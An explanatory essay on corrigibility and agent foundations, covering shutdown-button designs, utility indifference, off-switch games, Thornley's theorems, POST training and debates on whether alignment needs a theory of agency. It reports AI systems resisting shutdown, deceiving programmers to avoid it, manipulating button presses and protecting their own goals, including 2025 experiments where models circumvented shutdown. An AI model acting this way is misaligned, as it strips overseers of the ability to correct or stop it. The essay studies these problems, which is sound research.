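Abram Demski is looking for such a standard. In *Seeking Collaborators*, he says that a set of properties *tiles* if an agent with those properties, whose successor also has them, will never modify itself in a way that changes them. He thinks the main obstacle is self-trust. Dana, who expects to give in to cake, has a reason to lock it away from her future self. An AI that expected its future self to choose badly would likewise have a reason to rewrite its decision procedure, and the rewrite might remove something that kept it safe.

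An agent that could predict its future choices perfectly, and approved of them, would have no reason to modify itself. *Tiling Without Omniscience Dynamizing Faith in Joint Argmax*, a set of working notes, relaxes the assumption of perfect prediction. If the agent's error about its future best choice is worth at most ε, no self-modification looks more than ε better than leaving itself alone. The error doesn't grow through the proof, but the agent must also learn well enough for ε to shrink towards zero in every situation it might bring about by modifying itself, and the notes don't show that it will.

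Demski hopes to use an account of how an agent can trust itself to explain how people could have good reason to trust an AI. He writes in MATS's *Abram Demski*, a page for applicants to a research training programme, that there are still "fundamental unknowns" about how to argue that one agent can trust another. Testing helps less than usual because an intelligent agent can break a previously reliable pattern, often deliberately. A second MATS page describes even the best current safety arguments as "still highly informal". An agent considering its own future self can usually assume that they share a goal, but people overseeing an AI are often unsure whether it shares theirs, so they want to be able to correct it.

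### The shutdown button

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, described an agent that cooperates with correction. It tolerates or helps its programmers' attempts to change it or turn it off, doesn't manipulate or deceive them, repairs safety measures that break (or at least reports them), and preserves the programmers' control as it builds new systems. They then narrowed this to an agent with a shutdown button and listed five requirements for its utility function:

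1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent this.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or get someone else to.
4. It builds only successors that also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it pursues its normal goal.

In their model, the agent acts, sees whether the programmers press the button, and acts again. An obvious design gives it the normal utility function U_N if nobody presses the button, and a function U_S that rewards shutting down if somebody does. The difficulty is setting the size of that reward. Suppose the agent's work is worth 10 and the programmers have a 50% chance of pressing the button. The agent can deceive them to lower the chance to 10%, but this reduces the value of its work by 1. If shutting down is worth *c*, honesty has an expected utility of 5 + 0.5*c* and deception has 8.1 + 0.1*c*, so the agent deceives them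 whenever *c* is below 7.75. If it could instead raise the chance to 90% with the same reduction, it would do so whenever *c* was above 10.25. As the reduction gets smaller, the safe range shrinks towards exactly 10.

Soares and colleagues also rejected adding penalties for deception, because the agent would still gain from misleading people and would search for ways to do so that the penalty didn't cover. They compared this to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

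### Utility indifference

Stuart Armstrong had proposed setting the reward automatically. Armstrong (2010), in *Utility indifference*, imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI that misbehaves. A clever AI would try to gain control of the detonator or the person, unless it was indifferent to the explosion. In the shutdown model, if the agent's first action is *a*, its utility is

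U = U_N if nobody presses the button,

U = U_S + θ(*a*) if somebody does, where

θ(*a*) = E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] − E[U_S | pressed, *a*].

The correction θ makes the expected utility of *a* the same whether or not the button is pressed. If the chance of a press is *p*, the expected utility of *a* is (1 − *p*) E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] + *p* E[U_N | not pressed, *a*], which equals E[U_N | not pressed, *a*] for any *p*. The agent therefore gains nothing merely by changing the chance of a press.

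The formula makes the agent choose its first action as though nobody will ever press the button. As a result, it will start jobs that are dangerous to leave half finished, and if the button needs a new battery, it won't spend any money on one. It also has no reason to build the button into its successors, so it fails the fourth requirement.

It may even manipulate people after all. Suppose an agent runs an investment fund that is equally likely to earn 10 or nothing. If the owners press the button at random, the agent's expected utility is 5. But if the agent installs an alarm that gets them to press the button whenever the fund fails, the fund has always earned 10 when the button isn't pressed. The agent's expected utility then rises to 10, even though the fund earns no more than before.

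*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2019) made progress on the problem of agents neglecting to preserve their shutdown button. It describes a safety layer that gives agents an incentive to protect the layer's key elements, and proves that the layer works in a large set of "non-hostile" universes. In hostile universes, something other than the agent may be strong enough to break the layer.

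### Deferring to someone who may know better

Indifference makes the agent ignore the button. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2017), Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead tried to make it value the button as a source of information. A robot that is unsure what a person wants can take an action, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the person veto it.

Suppose a robot is considering an action that is worth +10 to a person with probability 0.6 and −20 with probability 0.4. Taking the action is worth −2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the person always allows the good action and vetoes the bad one, deferring to them is worth 0.6 × 10 = 6. If the person makes the wrong decision a fraction *e* of the time, deferring is worth 6 − 14*e*, which is worse than switching off once *e* exceeds about 43%. The robot then switches itself off, which is harmless. But if the robot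 were confident enough in the action to give it a positive expected value, a sufficiently error-prone person would lead it to act without deferring.

| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of deferring to a perfect overseer | Error rate at which deferring stops paying | What the robot does above that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | −2 | 6 | 43% | Switches itself off |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% | Acts without asking |
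| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% | Acts without asking |

So the robot has less reason to defer as it becomes surer of what people want, whether or not it is right. Soares and colleagues had raised a similar worry about agents that are uncertain of their goals. If programmers told such an agent to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it might study whether opiates or stimulants work better, and still resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging people, because its uncertainty would not extend to whether it should drug them.

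Private information can also undermine deference. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), by Garber and colleagues, shows that an AI may avoid shutdown even if the person is rational and both want the same thing. Suppose only the AI knows whether a product has passed its tests, and only its manager knows whether the customers are ready. All four combinations are equally likely. A launch is worth 10 if the tests passed and the customers are ready, 5 if only the tests passed, 4 if only the customers are ready, and −20 if neither holds. Not launching is worth 0. If the AI always asks, the manager allows the launch only when the customers are ready, and the average result is 3.5. If the AI launches without asking when the tests passed, and asks only when they failed, the average is 4.75. Asking would do equally well if the AI could report the test results and the manager could trust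 the report.

### Thornley's theorems

In *The shutdown problem*, Elliott Thornley (2024) asks how far the trouble depends on the details of an agent's design. Thornley considers an agent that can leave its shutdown button alone, try to prevent it from being pressed, or try to cause it to be pressed.

Under the First Theorem, an agent that prefers the outcome where nobody presses the button will try to prevent a press, and one with the opposite preference will try to cause it. This requires, among other conditions, that the agent's preferences don't depend on which other options are available, that it plans by reasoning backwards, and that it doesn't mind manipulating the button in itself. The Second Theorem suggests that an agent discriminating enough to be useful will often have one preference or the other. If its preferences are complete and it is indifferent between a short life and a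 long one, any improvement to either will create a preference. Under the Third Theorem, patient agents will accept losses now to influence the button later. If surviving brings 50 units ten steps from now, an agent that discounts by 10% a step would give up as many as about 17 units now to avoid certain shutdown, while one that discounts by 50% would give up only about 0.05.

*Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes an agent whose final goal is to be shut down. The agent does tasks for people only because they will then press its shutdown button, and if it ever escapes their control, it shuts itself down. Soares and colleagues had already pointed out that such an agent might do something terrible to get people to press the button, but the paper argues that this problem is not so serious.

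*Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) argues that theorems like these don't show that catastrophic AI would be hard to shut down. A dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when told to. An AI might similarly prefer to keep running until someone asks it to stop. An urgent request is also evidence that carrying on would be disastrous, so even an agent that cares only about results might comply.

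Thorstad makes a related objection to a theorem by Victoria Krakovna and Janos Kramar. They assume that an agent is equally likely to learn any reward function that does well in training. For each reward function that favours shutdown in a new situation, they can swap two rewards to get another that favours staying on. When there are many ways to stay on, shutdown is therefore unlikely. Thorstad replies that training does carry over to new situations, just as someone who has learned not to steal a garden snake won't steal an albino one.

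This second objection is convincing, because trained networks clearly apply what they have learned to at least some situations they haven't seen. The first is weaker because it works only for an agent that cares about what people want, and the shutdown button is there in case the agent doesn't.

Tests on models from 2025 support both sides. Thorstad describes an experiment in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. The three most capable models found a way to carry on in 88% to 95% of runs. Telling the models to comply with shutdown cut this to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting when told exactly how to let the shutdown happen. Much of the resistance was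 probably confusion about conflicting instructions, though a person in a hurry to stop an AI may not word the request carefully.

### Training an agent not to mind how long it runs

Thornley concludes from the theorems that a safe agent has to violate at least one of their conditions, and in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (2025) he drops completeness. POST stands for "preferences only between same-length trajectories", where a trajectory is a possible life of the agent. The agent may prefer one life to another of the same length, but it has no preference between lives of different lengths. Someone torn between an egg and a wedding album would choose the album if the egg were cracked, but no improvement or damage to either life, however large, would give a POST-agent a preference between two lives of different lengths.

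Thornley proves that, under further conditions, such an agent acts as if it were certain that it couldn't affect when it shuts down. Even an agent that wanted only paperclips would then use no resources to keep itself running. He thinks this is easier to train than obedience, because anyone can observe how long an agent ran, whereas it takes judgement to tell whether an agent pleased its user or manipulated them.

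The training method makes repetition unprofitable. The agent plays the same task many times without remembering its earlier choices. In round *i*, if it has already chosen this length *n* times and there are *k* lengths available, its score for collecting coins is multiplied by

λ^(*n* − (*i* − 1)/*k*), with λ between 0 and 1.

Suppose λ is 0.9 and an agent has chosen a short life in eight of ten rounds. In the eleventh, the multiplier is 0.9³ ≈ 0.73 for a short life and 0.9⁻³ ≈ 1.37 for a long one. Because the agent can't remember which length it has chosen less often, its best policy is to choose at random and then collect as many coins as it can.

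*Towards Shutdownable Agents via Stochastic Choice* first tested this on simple agents in grid mazes. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, extended it to neural networks and two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. In new mazes, the networks collected 11% or 18% more of the coins available for the length of life they chose than conventionally trained networks did, depending on the learning algorithm. Before training, Qwen chose the longer life with a probability of 99.5% and Llama with a probability of 79%. After training, both probabilities were within two percentage points of 50%.

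A harder test let the language models give up points to raise their chance of a longer life. With made-up numbers, a model might score 10 in a short life and 20 in a long one, with even odds. Giving up 2 points in either case could raise the chance of a long life to 90%, and the expected score from 15 to 17. *Towards Shutdownable Agents* reports that training lowered the average probability of making such a trade from 62% to 30% for Qwen and from 42% to 23% for Llama. The share of prompts where the trade was the most likely choice fell from 59% to 1% for Qwen and from 53% to 0% for Llama.

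The effects are clear on a kind of question the models hadn't trained on. But a system that interferes with its shutdown 30% of the time isn't safe, and picking a labelled option is much easier than running a long project. Llama also generalised too broadly, as it avoided influencing shutdown even when influencing it improved its score at every length.

Thorstad objects that the approach makes agents less useful. If a short life yields 1 coin and a long one yields 100, an agent that chooses between them at random averages 50.5, and its loss grows without limit as the long life yields more. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness ignores this loss. But it arises only when an agent controls its own lifespan, and a company that sets the stopping time itself would avoid most of it. I worry more that the agent could build successors that resist shutdown. In a comment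 on the work, one of its researchers concedes that POST alone doesn't guarantee against this, but adds that the agent won't sacrifice anything to hide such successors, so people would probably notice them.

### What a proof of corrigibility assumes

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) does cover successors. It replaces a single utility function with five scores, for waiting for approval, keeping the off switch working, telling the truth, avoiding irreversible effects, and doing the task. The weights α₁ to α₅ make the earlier scores dominate. For example, the task might be worth between −10 and 10, with a weight of 1, while waiting has a weight of 43, truthfulness 22 and low impact 21. Acting without approval would lower the waiting score by 2, so the agent would lose 86 points. It could gain at most 44 points from truthfulness, 21 from low impact and 20 from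 the task, which total 85, so it always waits.

The first theorem proves this for one decision, and only if all five scores are correct. The agent obeys because its designer scored waiting above everything else. It also asks for approval every time, which would make a coding agent tedious to use.

A later theorem covers many rounds, learned scores and agents that create others, provided that these inherit the same five values. Its assumptions are much stronger than they look. The error in the learned scores must be small in every possible history, not just on average, and Goodhart's law makes that kind of accuracy hard to get. The agent must also be so impatient that γ, the weight it gives to a reward one round later, is below 1/9. This is because one of the theorem's safety margins is smaller than α₄ but has to exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times a total of more than 4α₄. By Thornley's Third Theorem,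 patience makes agents willing to make sacrifices to influence the button, so this guarantee leaves out the agents that most need one. The bound also weakens quickly as the number of rounds grows. With γ at 0.05, ten rounds multiply the error by about 540 billion.

The guarantee that people will benefit holds only if an overseer switches the agent off whenever the available evidence favours doing so. If an attacker rewrites the agent, no program can decide in general whether it will ever misbehave, since such a program would solve the halting problem. But Nayebi shows that it is feasible to check the agent's behaviour over a limited number of steps.

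### Is there a definition yet?

Researchers now have several exact definitions for shutdown, but these definitions conflict. Thorstad drops the third of the 2015 requirements because he doesn't assume it is bad for an agent to encourage its own shutdown when its actions would lead to catastrophe.

Suppose a hospital technician is about to switch off an AI that knows the patient records haven't finished saving. Most people would want the AI to warn the technician. The robot in the off-switch game would do so, because it has information that the technician lacks. An agent with utility indifference plans as though nobody will switch it off, so it wouldn't spend any effort on a warning. A POST-agent has no reason to give up even a little to delay the shutdown. Nayebi's truthfulness score penalises false statements, so it wouldn't penalise the AI for staying silent.

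Correction in the broader sense used in 2015 has no accepted definition. The AI's warning might be honest advice or a way to buy time, and the words could be the same in both cases. To tell them apart, we need to know what counts as manipulation, which Thornley points out depends partly on what people prefer. Corrigibility was supposed to protect people from an AI whose values they had failed to specify, but the part that rules out manipulation can't be defined without some account of people's own values.

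## Is there a theory of agency to be found, and must alignment wait for it?

Manipulation, goals and optimisers have no accepted definitions, and the exact definitions of shutdown conflict with one another. One better theory might settle all of these, or each might need its own rough answer. Researchers disagree about whether alignment needs such a theory. Someone could believe that a clean theory of agency exists but developers don't need it, or that they need one but will never find it.

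### Confused, or just complicated?

In February 2026, Cole Wyeth, who had proved several of the results about AIXI and reflective oracles, questioned his field's best-known slogan in *We are confused about agency*. He thought the slogan, which is also the title, was about 65% likely to be wrong. MIRI uses "confused" to mean lacking the right concepts. Wyeth thinks most of these concepts already exist but are scattered across statistics, economics, game theory, learning theory and other fields that few people know well enough to connect. He thinks someone who connected them could explain agency about as well as evolution and genetics explain life, or perhaps a little worse.

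Wyeth compares agency to life. All living things obey thermodynamics and are products of evolution, and most share machinery such as DNA, but otherwise they work in many different ways, which biologists study one at a time. If agency is like that, researchers may never need an exact definition of "agent". Wyeth does think people are confused about narrower matters, such as what it would mean to read a learning system's knowledge, or for one system to reliably let another correct it. He would rather most researchers worked on these directly.

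Richard Ngo, an AI researcher who has worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, replied that the slogan doesn't mean there is no theory. He thinks expected-utility maximisation is the ruling theory, and that its anomalies suggest a better one exists. (Plausible examples are preferential gaps and the proof that leads Emmy to take $5 instead of $10.) He compared the situation to physics before Einstein, when physicists had many accurate equations about space and time, but telling them to study only the puzzles that affected their immediate problems would have been bad advice. Ngo would therefore start from the clearest anomalies, whether or not they look relevant to safety.

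Wyeth answered that expected utility works well for ideal agents and that the anomalies he cares about come from limits on time and memory. He sees no reason to expect one elegant theory of limited reasoners. Another commenter objected that a good theory of limited agents should reduce to the theory of ideal ones as the limits are lifted, as relativity reduces to Newton's mechanics at low speeds. Wyeth replied that this describes what a clean theory would look like if there were one. Ngo then accepted that his advice about method assumed a clean theory exists, and that this assumption was the real point of disagreement.

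Computer science gives Wyeth's view some support. Kosoy and Pathak's fast algorithm solves a problem that becomes NP-hard if a simplex replaces the ball of outcomes, a change that would make no difference to an ideal agent. If what a limited agent can do depends on details like this, a general theory of limited agents may have to consist largely of special cases.

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, one of the researchers behind logical induction, accepted the comparison with life but drew the opposite conclusion. Biologists before Darwin also had a large literature and a unifying scheme, Linnaeus's classification of species, but they lacked the most important idea in their subject. Even in 1900, biologists knew nothing of the networks through which genes switch each other on and off. Benson-Tilsen added that complicated things can have a deep order. A laptop's operating system has to contain a lot of detail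 about keyboards and screens, but its programmers wrote it in layers that make it far easier to understand than the machine code it becomes. Wyeth thought the study of agency today was more formal and unified than biology was in 1800, though he said he didn't know the history well enough to be sure.

Benson-Tilsen's example is a good reason not to trust researchers' feeling that their field's concepts are adequate. But the same reasoning would apply to any field at any time, so it can't show that this one lacks an idea as fundamental as Darwin's.

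In another exchange under *We are confused about agency*, one participant said he had no trouble pointing out agents, and another gave him a list to classify. He counted a dog, an ant swarm and Amazon as agents, but not evolution, and he wasn't sure about a thermostat. He regards agents as a loose cluster of things that learn and plan, with no sharp boundary. The objection was that giving up a rigorous definition is a serious loss for AI safety. He replied that it was a loss only for safety plans that rely on one, and that he mostly dislikes those plans. The dispute about whether "agent" has a clean definition therefore depends partly on what people want the definition for.

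### Momentum and fitness

Ngo had held the opposite view eight years earlier, in 2018, when he gave the name *realism about rationality* to the idea that intelligence is more like momentum than like evolutionary fitness. Momentum is mass times velocity, for any object. Fitness is as central to biology, but nobody can write a short formula that calculates it from an organism's traits, because it depends on the organism's whole body and surroundings. Thick fur, for example, helps an animal in the Arctic but can kill it in a desert. According to Ngo, realists find it natural to think that there is one ideal decision theory, that a given body of evidence justifies one particular degree of belief even for a reasoner with limited computing power, and that contradictory preferences are bad even when they do no harm. He doubted all this, mainly because human minds and neural networks both look messy.

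Abram Demski, then at MIRI, said that rationality is probably closer to fitness. He didn't think this weakened the case for studying it, since fitness is part of the theory of evolution, which biologists are better off having.

Rohin Shah disagreed about the uses of a messy theory, arguing that a theory that predicts only roughly can support conclusions close to it but not many layers of further conclusions. Engineers build complicated things by stacking abstractions, which works only if each one is extremely reliable. A programmer who writes *x* + *y*, for example, doesn't have to think about the circuits that add the numbers. To learn how an antidepressant works, Shah said, it is better to study its effects on animals than to study evolutionary fitness.

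Demski's counterexample was kin selection, the theory of why animals help their relatives. Its central result, Hamilton's rule, is that a gene for helping spreads when *rb* > *c*, where *c* is the fitness the helper loses, *b* is the fitness the relative gains and *r* measures how closely the two are related. For full siblings *r* is one half, so the relative must gain more than twice what the helper loses. The rule relates changes in fitness precisely, even though nobody can calculate an animal's fitness from scratch.

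Some theorems about agents resemble Hamilton's rule. Richens and colleagues, for instance, proved without having to define agents in general that an observer can extract a world model from a capable agent's policy. Such results could accumulate even if Ngo was right in 2018 that intelligence has no simple formula. It is less clear whether anyone can build on them in Shah's sense, because most rest on assumptions that real systems violate.

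Shah also divided the case for MIRI's research into three claims: that there is more to learn about rational agents, that learning it would help people build AI systems they understand better, and that this could happen in time to matter. He accepted the first, partly accepted the second and rejected the third. Demski was also pessimistic about the third, but even more so about aligning AI without the theory, so he worked as though there were time. Demski suspected that their dispute depended little on how "real" rationality is. Shah thought they disagreed mainly about the second claim. He said his views would shift significantly if he came to believe that rationality had an equivalent of the theory of evolution, but that this wouldn't change his mind about whether additional work of MIRI's kind was more valuable.

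Ngo has since changed his mind. In a comment on Alex Altair's 2025 essay *Agent foundations*, he wrote that he now holds something very close to the view he had named, and that people should treat sociology and ethics much more like physics. In *Richard Ngo's Shortform*, he adds that the principles of agency are "scale-free", so evidence about economies and governments can help with AI alignment, and vice versa. If he is right, researchers could test a theory of agency on companies and states before anyone builds a dangerous AI.

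### Theory without experiments

Altair's essay defends a research method that puzzles many outsiders. Altair studies a real phenomenon, as scientists do, but almost entirely by reading mathematics, thinking and trying to prove theorems, and finds it hard to see how experiments would help. Powerful agents don't exist yet, and building one to experiment on would be too dangerous. Altair thinks present models don't show the relevant behaviour.

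Altair thinks that anyone who has lived among people for decades has enough data for a theory of agency and only lacks an understanding of that data. Chemists, by contrast, need experiments because everyday observation is compatible with many different laws of matter. Altair compares the theory of agency to the theory of computation. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will eventually stop, and no computer built since has changed that. Altair suggests that people in Charles Babbage's time could have worked out much of the theory of computation, without transistors, if they had thought the world depended on it.

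The longest reply came from an anonymous reader who described themselves as an outsider to AI safety. They argued that people remember the elegant mathematics that turned out to describe the world and forget the far larger amount that didn't. They added that computation may be unusual in having such a neat definition, since many notions that seem just as clear have never been given one. They also said that researchers can already study people and current AI models, which are both fairly intelligent and somewhat agent-like, and that anyone can test the models cheaply. They asked why a theory that explains neither should be right about the first powerful AI, which Soares himself expected to be a mess of "spaghetti-code" with no clearly separate goal.

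A second reader answered that relativity, information theory and Turing machines all began with somebody thinking, and that most experiments are forgotten too. The critic replied that such ideas succeeded because people later checked them against observation. Another commenter compared agent foundations to string theory, which describes energies that no experiment can reach. Altair rejected the comparison because the aim is a theory that makes testable predictions about present and near-future systems. After a little over three years, no theory was ready to test, and it might take a few more years.

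A commenter also questioned the Turing example, pointing out that Turing was answering David Hilbert's question in pure logic, and that the answer became useful for building computers only later. Altair had described Turing as trying to understand computation to build better machines, but conceded some doubt about this. If the commenter is right, the example shows that theory can come before machines, but not that people can aim theory at a practical problem in advance.

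Other theorists have found experiments worth running. Kwa and colleagues measured real reward models to see whether their theorem about heavy tails applied, and Richens and colleagues found by experiment that their extraction method works in cases their proof doesn't cover. In the comments on *Agent foundations*, Wyeth offered the prediction that language models, without extra training, would be reasonably good at predicting the output of randomly chosen programs. This proved correct, though he called the connection to theory very loose.

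The chess network Leela is the best evidence for the critic. In thousands of hard puzzles, it looks ahead, finds the winning move and then plays something else. Someone reasoning about ideal search would have had no reason to expect this, and the gap between the move found and the move played matters to anyone who hopes to read a system's intentions from its internal search. Altair could reply that Leela isn't the kind of powerful agent the theory is for, but the definitions Altair wants are supposed to help people build such agents safely, and those people will presumably start from trained networks.

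### A precedent from cryptography

Mathematicians have defined other informal ideas besides computation, such as the security of a cipher. For most of history, a cipher counted as secure if nobody had broken it. In 1982 Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali proposed a definition that amounts to a game. An attacker picks two messages, receives an encryption of one, chosen by a coin flip, and guesses which it is. The cipher is secure if no attacker with a realistic amount of computing power can guess correctly noticeably more than half the time.

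Surprisingly, this definition rules out every public-key encryption scheme in which the same message always produces the same ciphertext, even if nobody can undo the encryption. In public-key encryption, anybody can encrypt a message, but only the recipient can decrypt it. If voters send "yes" or "no" using such a scheme, an eavesdropper can encrypt both words and see which result matches the vote. Cryptographers now mix fresh randomness into each message to prevent this.

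In 2026 Goldwasser founded the Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) with Vinod Vaikuntanathan, a fellow cryptographer, and Adam Tauman Kalai, who left OpenAI's safety staff to do so. They hope to repeat that earlier success in AI safety. They want to state safety properties in advance, prove which are achievable under explicit assumptions, and design mechanisms whose guarantees people can analyse before deployment. They also want to know whether guarantees still hold when developers combine models, tools and people into larger systems. The founders consider testing crucial for finding failures but point out that it cannot show that an important class of failures is absent.

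The precedent of cryptography suggests a position between Wyeth's and Ngo's. Cryptographers defined encryption, then signatures, then proofs that reveal nothing beyond the truth of a statement, each with its own security game, but never produced a single theory of trust or secrecy. A collection of exact definitions for separate safety problems would fit Wyeth's view that agency has many parts, and would still give Wentworth some of the True Names he wants.

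The hard part of copying the method is deciding who wins the game. In Goldwasser and Micali's version, the attacker either names the right message or doesn't. In a game where an AI tries to manipulate a person, a referee would have to decide when a changed mind counts as a loss for the person, and we lack the definition needed to decide that. Cryptographers also design their schemes, whereas AI developers train a network and then try to find out what it does. RESI may therefore make faster progress on the arrangements around a model, such as how it delegates work and how others verify the results, than on the model's own aims.

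### Four reasons to want the theory

People who say that alignment needs agent foundations don't all mean the same thing. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs as a Useful Path*, sorted the published and informal arguments into four. ("Highly reliable agent design" was MIRI's name for the part of its 2014 agenda about how an agent should reason and decide.)

| Argument | What the research has to deliver | Must alignment wait for it? |
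|---|---|---|
| Incidental utility | Better understanding of some ways AI could fail | No |
| Deconfusion | Clearer concepts, even without a precise theory | Yes |
| Precise specification | A theory exact enough to build at least one aligned system from the ground up | Yes |
| Prediction | A theory that says roughly what any AI system will do, however people built it | Yes |

Precise specification and prediction are stronger versions of the deconfusion argument. Rice and Manheim compare the difference between the two to the difference between "there exists" and "for all". A careful programmer can write a program and prove that it stops, but Turing showed that no method can determine, for every program, whether it stops. The same limit applies to a theory that predicts every possible AI exactly, so defenders of the prediction argument have to settle for rough predictions or a limited class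 of systems.

Precise specification avoids the barrier, but companies already build capable systems by training networks. They would switch to systems built from a theory only if those were about as capable, or if governments forbade the trained ones. Deconfusion requires less than either of the other approaches, which also makes it the hardest to assess. If researchers publish clearer concepts and nobody builds anything with them, it isn't obvious whether the research has succeeded.

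### Dewey's doubts

In 2017 Daniel Dewey published the most detailed assessment by a sceptic. He led the work on technical AI safety at the Open Philanthropy Project, a funder of MIRI, and he and his colleagues had spent more than a hundred hours trying to write down the case for highly reliable agent design. He gave the research a 20% chance of significantly helping to build aligned systems if it matured and people did little other work on alignment. Because he expected other work to go ahead, he used a figure of about 10% for decisions.

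He agreed with MIRI that AIXI and causal decision theory are unsatisfying, and that some design mistakes could be catastrophic. But he knew of no case where a complete set of axioms for an AI system had helped anyone predict, explain or fix a problem in a real system. AIXI was by then seventeen years old. Two very accomplished machine-learning researchers had told him that it inspired their work, but he thought this was weaker support than MIRI's argument needed.

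Few AI researchers had taken up the work either. Open Philanthropy had asked seven computer science professors and a graduate student to review MIRI papers, and the reviewers and Open Philanthropy's own advisers thought the research had little potential to reduce risk. Dewey treated this as real but limited evidence, since he thought MIRI's decision theory was a significant advance even though professional philosophers had mostly ignored it.

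Dewey's main reason was that he thought it better to train AI systems to reason in ways that people demonstrate or approve of. Such a system could reach a terrible decision only through a series of steps that people would endorse. It wouldn't have to copy human judgement perfectly. Dewey borrowed an image from the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, in which the right understanding of human wishes lies in the middle of a wide crater of good-enough ones. A system that lands anywhere in the crater would at least ask people what they want and avoid manipulating them, and their answers would move it towards the centre.

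Soares replied with an example from software. In the early 1970s, the designers of the C programming language chose to mark the end of a piece of text with a special character instead of storing its length. The choice looked minor, but a program that misses the marker, or copies a longer text than it has room for, can read or overwrite other parts of the computer's memory, and attackers have exploited such errors for decades. He feared that early design choices in AI could also look minor and cause lasting problems. But he expected a careful team either to fail to build the system at all, or to build one that was visibly misaligned and find no way to fix it. He thought this was more likely than a catastrophe.

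Dewey was right that advanced AI would grow out of machine learning and learn a great deal from human writing. His alternative has been only partly tried, because developers now also reward models for getting the right answer or making a program pass its tests, which doesn't require anyone to endorse the steps in between. The crater also needs steep enough sides. Cross and colleagues showed that an agent can agree with people almost everywhere and still choose the worst possible outcome once it optimises hard enough, though they didn't show that training is likely to produce such an agent.

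He still wanted someone to fund the research, since hardly anyone else would do it and he might be wrong.

### MIRI changes its plan

In January 2024, Malo Bourgon, MIRI's new chief executive, announced that the institute would put policy and public communication ahead of research. MIRI thought it very unlikely that alignment research would progress fast enough to prevent human extinction, so it would press for an international agreement to halt progress towards AI smarter than people. In a poll of most of its researchers a few months earlier, the median estimate of the time until human-level general AI was nine years and the mean was 14.6 years.

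The research programme that Soares had described in 2020 as largely a failure was the engineering-heavy one that MIRI began in 2017, not agent foundations. MIRI's leaders still thought that people understood far too little theory to align a smarter-than-human system, and they no longer expected that understanding to come in time. If alignment has to wait for understanding, and understanding is slow, then building such a system has to wait too. One staff member disagreed, arguing that in the longer run MIRI would contribute more through research than through advocacy.

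Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, reported that the change had ended both the Agent Foundations team and his job. In a discussion of *MIRI's 2025 Fundraiser*, an employee, speaking personally, called the team's record a "slam dunk" and said that many of its ideas had become basic to how people discuss agency in AI. That is a fair description of the team's influence on this literature, but it doesn't meet Dewey's standard, which was whether anyone had used the ideas to find or fix a fault in a working system.

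The founders of RESI also think time is short, but they are more hopeful. When asked whether their approach is fast enough, they say that it has to be, and that cryptography moved quickly once the right people were asking the right questions. They also expect AI tools to help, and hope that partial results will be useful along the way. However, cryptographers were not competing with anyone trying to finish the attacker's side first.

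### Training and testing instead

Joe Carlsmith's *Giving AIs safe motivations* (2025) describes four steps by which developers might succeed without waiting for a theory of agency. First, they make sure that an AI follows instructions in situations where a failure would do little harm. Second, they check that it isn't faking good behaviour to pass their tests. Third, they study how such behaviour carries over to new situations until they can predict it well. Finally, they give the AI instructions that rule out going rogue, and rely on it to follow them in the dangerous situations they couldn't test.

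For a coding agent, a safe situation might be a sealed test computer, and a dangerous one might be a company's live servers, from which it could copy itself elsewhere. If the agent passes all of 10,000 independent tests on the sealed computer, we can say with 95% confidence that it fails less than about 0.03% of the time in situations of that kind. That still allows up to about 300 failures in a million tasks, and the tests don't give a failure rate for the live servers. The third step has to estimate that rate from evidence about how earlier models behaved when their circumstances changed.

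Carlsmith's approach is to predict what a system will do in a given situation instead of identifying what it wants, so it needs no definition of a goal. But the second step still partly depends on what the system wants. A model that behaves well because it was trained to and one that behaves well because it suspects a test will produce the same results on the test. To distinguish them, an evaluator needs at least a rough idea of what the model is trying to achieve.

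Companies already follow something like the beginning of this route, and they describe the target in ordinary language. On 29 October 2026 OpenAI reorganised its Model Spec, the public description of how its models should behave, around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimization, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that more capable models need judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The Spec relies on the model having learned from human writing what people mean by "harm", and doesn't define the word exactly. For everyday requests this evidently works well enough for a great many people to use the products.

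It is harder to say how far to trust the approach in more serious cases. In October 2026 METR reviewed Anthropic's claim that, as of July, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. METR's best guess was that the claim was true, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, and less because of safeguards or alignment training. It called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and wasn't confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk.

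That finding doesn't strongly support either side. If the models were harmless mainly because they couldn't do enough damage, their good record isn't evidence that testing and values written in prose will work for more capable models. But METR's complaint was that the evidence was insufficient, which better monitoring and more thorough tests might fix. It didn't conclude that evaluators need a theory of agency first.

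A missing definition begins to matter when a model appears to protect its own goals. In October 2026 Apollo Research, a safety laboratory, reported that GLM-5.3, a Chinese language model, occasionally reasons unprompted about how its actions during training will shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals it believed its developers wanted it to have, but Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

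Researchers found this by reading what the model wrote, without a theory of goals. Deciding how worried to be would be harder, because the model could have written it for different reasons. It might have a goal of its own that happens to match what its developers want. It might want whatever they want, in which case it should stop protecting the old goal once it learns that they have changed their minds. Or it might be imitating the many stories in which an AI protects its goal, with little effect on what it does.

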